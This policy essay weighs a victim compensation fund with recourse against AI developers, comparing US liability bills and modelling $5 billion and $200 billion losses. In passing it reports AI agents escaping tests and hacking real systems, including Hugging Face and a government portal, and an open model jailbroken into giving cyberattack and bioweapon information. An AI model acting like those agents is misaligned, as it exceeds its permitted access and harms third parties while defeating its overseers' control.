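
A fund that pays victims and then charges the developer could work well for a large AI accident with an obvious cause and a rich developer. If the loss were several times larger than the developer's assets, the fund would recover only part of it, and it would do nothing about a disaster that left no survivors. None of the main American proposals of 2025 and 2026 appears to create such a fund. Most would make developers easier to sue, but victims would still have to wait for a court. The main backstop proposal would make more money available to victims but doesn't set out how the government would recover its share from the developer responsible.

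### Laws and proposals in December 2026

The Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Eastland reports that Trump has also said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand.

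Existing law may not support this plan. Law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own, and it doesn't allow lawsuits over negligently designed software. Weil warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it "and yet no one could be liable".

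A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would amend the hacking law. As 葉 (2026) describes it in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it ran an agent knowing that the agent would recklessly cause damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack. Both would face civil and criminal liability. Hawley had earlier spoken of punishing "reckless" design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable safeguards.

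The Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Representative Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft on 7 October, would make developers liable for harm their AI agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care (press release, Targeted News Service). Another discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (the newsletter Transformer, December 2026). Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies. It would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

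The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written the most detailed liability proposal. Its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. An event would qualify if it killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did $1 billion of property damage. The bill covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Victims could sue individually or as a class, up to six years after discovering the injury, and an attorney general could seek civil penalties.

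CSIS would introduce its federal backstop only after the government had collected data on AI incidents and worked out which losses insurers won't cover. It cites a sketch in which each developer covers roughly the first $500 million through insurance or its own funds, and an industry pool provides tens of billions more.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three approaches: liability (the stick), immunity in return for audits and openness (the carrot), and no-fault compensation (the net). As with car insurance, the effect of no-fault compensation on safety would depend on what the scheme charged the developer.

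| Proposal | Who pays victims | Who can charge the developer | Standard | Limit on the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, which the administration favours | The defendant, after a lawsuit or settlement | Victims and public authorities | Usually negligence | What the firm and its insurers can pay |
| Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill | The developer or operator | Federal and state attorneys general, and plaintiffs in civil cases | Lack of reasonable safeguards, plus actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack | No cap announced |
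| CLAIM Act draft | The developer | People harmed by its agents | Strict liability | No cap announced |
| SAFE AI Act draft | The developer | Not settled | Liability for unintended actions | No cap announced |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | The developer | Victims and an attorney general | Strict liability for catastrophic harm | None |
| Staged federal backstop | Insurers, then an industry pool, then the government | Insurers and the pool | Not settled | About $500 million plus the firm's share of the pool |
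| No-fault compensation | The scheme | Depends on the design | Victims needn't prove fault | Depends on the design |

Legislators could add a fund to the Future of Life Institute's bill. The fund would pay victims first and then use an independent right of recourse against the developer, so it would have to prove only that the developer's model caused the harm.

### Can anyone trace the harm to one developer?

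Harm is easiest to trace to a developer when an agent escapes from the developer's test, because no customer or user shares the blame. In 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents (about 1,200 according to 葉) hacked the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, and Google has disclosed that Gemini hacked three companies during testing in May.

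These cases show that attribution is possible, but they are a biased sample. The public knows about many of them because the developers disclosed them, and an escape that a developer hid would not be on the list. A fund that had to rely on developers' own reports would also charge developers more for being honest. If two developers behave the same way, but one reports every incident and the other reports half, the second faces half the expected charge.

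A duty to report and keep evidence would reduce this problem. Illinois already requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A bill in the House of Representatives would make companies report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Companies would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and telemetry (a record of what the system did), according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A recourse statute could also require courts to presume that the developer's model caused the harm if these records are missing.

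A developer's contracts with its customers could limit how much a fund recovers through subrogation. Suppose a software company pays a developer $2 million a year for access to a model and uses it to build an agent that manages hospital records. The agent deletes the records, causing $1 billion of harm to hospitals and patients. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to 12 months of a customer's fees, so under similar terms the software company could recover only $2 million from the developer. A fund that compensated the software company and then used subrogation would be bound by the same limit. The hospitals and patients never agreed to that limit, and an independent right of recourse would not depend on the contract.

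The Future of Life Institute's bill would make only developers liable, not deployers (companies that put a model to use), and would void contracts that require deployers to cover a developer's losses. If several developers built the model in stages, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide the damages according to how much each contributed. A fund would therefore have a rich defendant and a simple case. But a deployer that switched off a safeguard to save money would pay nothing under the bill, although victims could still sue it under existing law.

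The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would keep more pressure on deployers. According to a law firm's summary, Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), deployers could be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but could ask the court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and solvent. A fund could combine the two approaches by charging the developer in full and letting the developer recover a share from a careless deployer. The fund would get its money without waiting for the developer and deployer to settle their dispute.

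Criminal users are plainly to blame but can rarely pay. Charging the developer for all the harm may be excessive if the model helped the criminal only a little. Suppose an attack had a 40% chance of succeeding without the model and a 50% chance with it. The model accounts for 10 of the 50 percentage points, or a fifth of the expected harm, so the right charge for an attack that causes $5 billion in harm would be $1 billion. A court would struggle to estimate these percentages for a single attack, but it could use tests that compare what people can do with and without the model.

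Openly released models are the hardest case. Anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on a private computer, where the developer keeps no records. Investigators may never learn which model an attacker used. The Future of Life Institute proposes holding the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model, or from modified versions of it, for five years after release. That would cover harm by attackers who remove safeguards in a predictable way, but the developer would pay nothing if nobody could identify the model.

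This rule could also stop some releases that do more good than harm. A company that gives a model away earns little from the people who benefit, but it would owe the full cost of a catastrophe. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that open models help defenders. A government that agreed could subsidize part of the risk, but it would have to estimate the cost publicly before any attack.

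### Could developers pay?

Insurance would cover very little of a catastrophic loss. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which is large for a market where specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. General policies may not help either. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed its social media services to be addictive. An insurer could make a similar argument about a negligently designed AI model.

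Most of the money would have to come from the developers, whose finances differ greatly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a profit of more than $130 billion for 2025, so about two months of profit would cover a $20 billion loss. The same loss would be more than 13 times the $1.5 billion copyright settlement that Anthropic agreed to pay from its own funds. Anthropic is reportedly considering using investors' money for future settlements.

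A young company can also pay by selling new shares. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale. At that value, it could raise $20 billion by selling about 4% of itself. If a catastrophe cut its value to $50 billion, it would have to sell 40%. If its value fell below $20 billion, it couldn't raise the money.

An AI developer may lose value especially fast after a disaster. BP could keep selling oil while it paid for the Gulf spill, but a government might order an AI developer to switch off the model that earned most of its revenue. A developer that rents its computers also has few physical assets to sell. A fund should therefore judge ability to pay by what a developer would be worth after a serious accident. If the developer has a parent company, the statute should charge the parent too.

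### Would a fault test work when standards change within months?

Under a fault test, a court must decide what a reasonable developer would have done at the time, which is difficult when researchers are still discovering how to test and control the technology. Calo thinks negligence law can nevertheless push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Fault will also be easy to establish in some cases. The law professor Anat Lior points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's software.

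Other cases will depend on timing. Suppose a developer releases a model in March after it passes every test then in common use. In June, researchers publish a better test that would have revealed a dangerous flaw. The developer keeps selling the model without running the new test, and an accident happens in September. Releasing the model was probably reasonable, but selling it in August without running the new test may not have been. When the case reaches court years later, the test may seem so basic that jurors find it hard to believe developers worked without it.

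A statute could reduce the guesswork by having an agency publish dated standards and a deadline for adopting each one. Some legislators would instead license private bodies to verify AI systems. A bill in Ohio would create a presumption that a developer wasn't liable for the kinds of harm a verifier had checked for. Rebutting the presumption would require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a material misrepresentation to the verifier or the concealment of serious risks.

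That presumption would be stronger than the one California's safety certificates give utilities, which fails once opponents raise a serious doubt. If Ohio's rule applied to a fund's right of recourse, a developer that passed verification and then carelessly ignored a warning would owe the fund nothing unless it had also hidden the warning. Weil adds that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers may look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that the state would license the verifiers and ban their staff from owning shares in the companies they check, but verifiers would still want to be hired again.

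Verification would be better used to lower the fee a developer pays before an accident. Developers would still have a reason to pass verification, but one certified by mistake would not escape the charge after an accident.

Strict liability avoids the argument about standards and doesn't require victims to find evidence held inside a laboratory. This is one of the main reasons the Future of Life Institute favours it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability to the Senate in September. Negligence still has the advantage Shavell found for firms that can't pay for the whole loss. A fund could keep some of that advantage by charging every developer for the harm and adding a penalty for proven carelessness, but the penalty would have no effect if the ordinary charge had already used up the firm's assets.

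### Could the fund reach foreign developers?

The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to appoint an agent in the United States to accept lawsuits on its behalf before it makes an AI system available there. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary of the bill, a developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the country, and the attorney general could ask a court to block the deployment.

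This would help a fund start a case but not collect the money. If a foreign developer has $100 million in American bank accounts and owes $5 billion, the fund must persuade a court in the developer's country to make it pay the rest. A Chinese court may refuse to enforce an American judgment against a leading Chinese company. The fund could instead require foreign developers to post collateral in the United States before selling there. A company that earned $200 million a year from American customers would not post $5 billion, so the requirement would have to be smaller or it would act as a ban.

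None of this stops someone from downloading an open model released abroad. The developer may have no American office, customers or assets, and copies will remain on private computers after a court blocks the original website. Kimi K3 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the British security company Mindgard got it to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. If someone used such a model for a catastrophic attack in the United States, the fund could pay the victims but would probably recover nothing from the developer.

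American developers would object that paying for harm puts them at a disadvantage to some foreign rivals that don't pay. The objection has some force, but exempting American developers would remove the incentive to prevent harm from the companies the fund can reach. Taxpayers should cover losses caused by developers the fund can't reach, because charging American companies for those losses would make them pay for risks they can't control.

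American AI systems can also harm people abroad. The systems that OpenAI's agents broke into included an Australian government Medicare portal. An American fund might pay only victims in the United States, leaving foreign victims to rely on their own countries' laws. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A revised EU directive on defective products covers AI software and takes effect in December 2026, but the original version led to few successful claims.

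### A $5 billion cyber incident

Suppose an agent escapes from a test at a rich American developer and corrupts the computer systems of 2,000 businesses and hospitals, causing $5 billion in harm. The developer's records show what happened. A fund pays the victims within three months, and the developer is charged a $5 billion levy. It has to pay the levy before it can challenge it, as NAM did in Groningen. If it could delay payment, a four-year dispute would add about $1.55 billion in interest at 7%.

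In this case, the fund does almost everything its supporters want. A hospital that can't wait years for a judgment gets money from the fund to rebuild its records, and the developer still pays for all the harm. The fund only has to lend the money for a short time.

Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, disrupting hospitals would probably count as a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. An attack that stopped 2,000 shops from taking payments might do as much financial harm but not qualify, because it might not damage property or infrastructure. A fund for cyber incidents should therefore define a catastrophe using a threshold that counts financial losses of every kind.

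The layered backstop would do much less for safety in this case. The developer that caused the harm would pay the first $500 million of a $5 billion loss. If it and four other developers shared the remaining $4.5 billion equally through the pool, each would owe $900 million. The developer that caused the harm would therefore pay $1.4 billion in all, or 28% of the loss.

Suppose that developer could have cut the yearly chance of this accident from 2% to 1% by spending $30 million a year. If the accident would cost it $5 billion, the precaution saves it $50 million a year on average, so it takes the precaution. If the charge is only $1.4 billion, the precaution saves it $14 million a year, so it doesn't. The pool could fix this by paying victims immediately and then recovering the whole $4.5 billion from the developer at fault, provided that developer could afford it.

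### A $200 billion loss

Now suppose a flaw in a widely used model causes $200 billion of harm to thousands of otherwise unrelated businesses. The developer can pay at most $50 billion. An industry pool provides another $30 billion, and taxpayers must pay the remaining $120 billion.

The United States could afford this, since $120 billion is less than 2% of what the federal government spends in a year. It would have to borrow the money and decide whom to pay first. Injured people and families who have lost their income should come before large companies, which can borrow and may have insurance.

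The incentive is much weaker than in the smaller case. A precaution that cut the yearly chance of the accident from 2% to 1% would save society $2 billion a year, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $500 million. A fault test would raise the developer's saving to $1 billion, provided courts could apply it accurately. An advance fee for the $150 billion the developer couldn't pay would fall by $1.5 billion if the developer took the precaution. Together with the $500 million from strict liability, that would restore the full $2 billion incentive, but someone would have to price the risk correctly.

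The fund might also face disputes over whether an event was covered. The pharmaceutical company Merck spent years arguing with its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which the insurers said fell under an exclusion for acts of war. They settled in January 2024. An AI statute would need to specify in advance whether the fund pays when a foreign government uses an American developer's model in an attack, and whether the developer owes anything. CSIS recommends defining the type of failure, the minimum loss and the official who certifies the event.

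Pressure to forgive the charge would be strongest when it was time to collect the $50 billion. Hospitals, banks and the armed forces might be using the developer's models, and its engineers might be the people best able to repair the damage. Congress protected the airlines after the September 11 attacks, and Japan kept TEPCO in business after Fukushima, partly for similar reasons.

The government could avoid a shutdown by taking the developer's shares instead of its cash. If it took all of them, the existing shareholders would lose their entire investment, as they would in a bankruptcy, but the company could keep operating. Lenders should also bear losses, which TEPCO's lenders did not. Because the government would own a company it also had to regulate, it should sell the shares as soon as it could get a fair price.

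### A loss nobody survives to claim

A disaster far short of human extinction can damage the institutions a fund depends on. A fund that held technology shares could lose much of its money in the same week that victims needed it. An attack on banks or identity records could prevent it from paying anyone. The fund should therefore hold safer assets, keep offline copies of essential records and be able to make simple emergency payments before it assesses each claim. If the courts were closed, officials could still bill the developer through a levy.

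Preparations like these help only while a government still functions. After a collapse, survivors would need food and medicine far more than a claim on a fund, and there might be nobody able to collect from the developer. If everyone died, nobody would receive an award and the developer would not be charged. A larger fund or a stronger right of recourse would not help in either case.

A developer may still be careful because its owners and employees would die too. But they may value their own lives more than everyone else's, which gives the developer less reason to be careful than society has. Competition can weaken the incentive further. A developer that believes a rival will build the same dangerous system next month may think stopping achieves nothing, and the rival may think the same.

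Only measures that take effect before the disaster can reduce this risk. A government could block an unsafe model, as the Senate draft would allow, require tests during training, or charge the kind of advance fee that Trout proposes. If smaller accidents occurred that revealed the same danger, it could also charge heavily for those, as Weil suggests. A compensation fund should never count as a reason to allow a system that might kill everyone.

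### Is a fund worth creating?

The best argument for a fund is that it could meet victims' immediate needs without making them wait for a long technical dispute to end. Thousands of small businesses can't each hire experts to examine a model, and many would accept a poor settlement because they needed the money. A fund could hire those experts once, demand the developer's records, and refuse low settlements. It could also pay victims in full when the developer can't, which no liability bill can do.

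Private insurance might make part of the fund unnecessary. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about whether AI is insurable will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover some claims and a specialised market will develop. CSIS answers that if they are right, its backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing.

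That underestimates the cost of an unused promise. If there is a 1% chance each year of a $200 billion accident, and taxpayers would have to pay $120 billion of it, the promise has an expected cost of $1.2 billion a year, even in a decade without an accident. A working market for $50 million policies would barely change this figure. A government that recorded the cost as zero would have no reason to charge developers for it.

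The more serious danger is that the government will forgive a developer's debt for political reasons. In September 2026 the White House announced that AI executives had signed safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding", Roll Call reports. At a Senate hearing the next day, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China. After an accident, a developer could cite that need to argue against paying a $5 billion bill, and an administration that had promoted the industry might agree. Legislators can also give up the right to recover the money before any accident happens, as India did when it removed most recourse against nuclear suppliers.

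Forgiving the developer's charge would do the most harm after the $5 billion incident. Without a fund, the developer would probably face thousands of lawsuits and might pay a large part of the loss. If a fund paid the victims, took over their claims and then forgave the charge, the developer would have less reason to be careful than it has today. In the $200 billion case, forgiving the charge would remove a smaller share of the incentive society needs, because the developer could not have paid most of it anyway.

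Legislators can make it harder to forgive the bill by requiring the fund to send it automatically and publish its reasons for any reduction. They could also let state attorneys general collect the money if the fund hasn't acted within a year. More than a dozen attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident, so some would probably use the power. Congress could still change the law after an accident, but only by a public vote.
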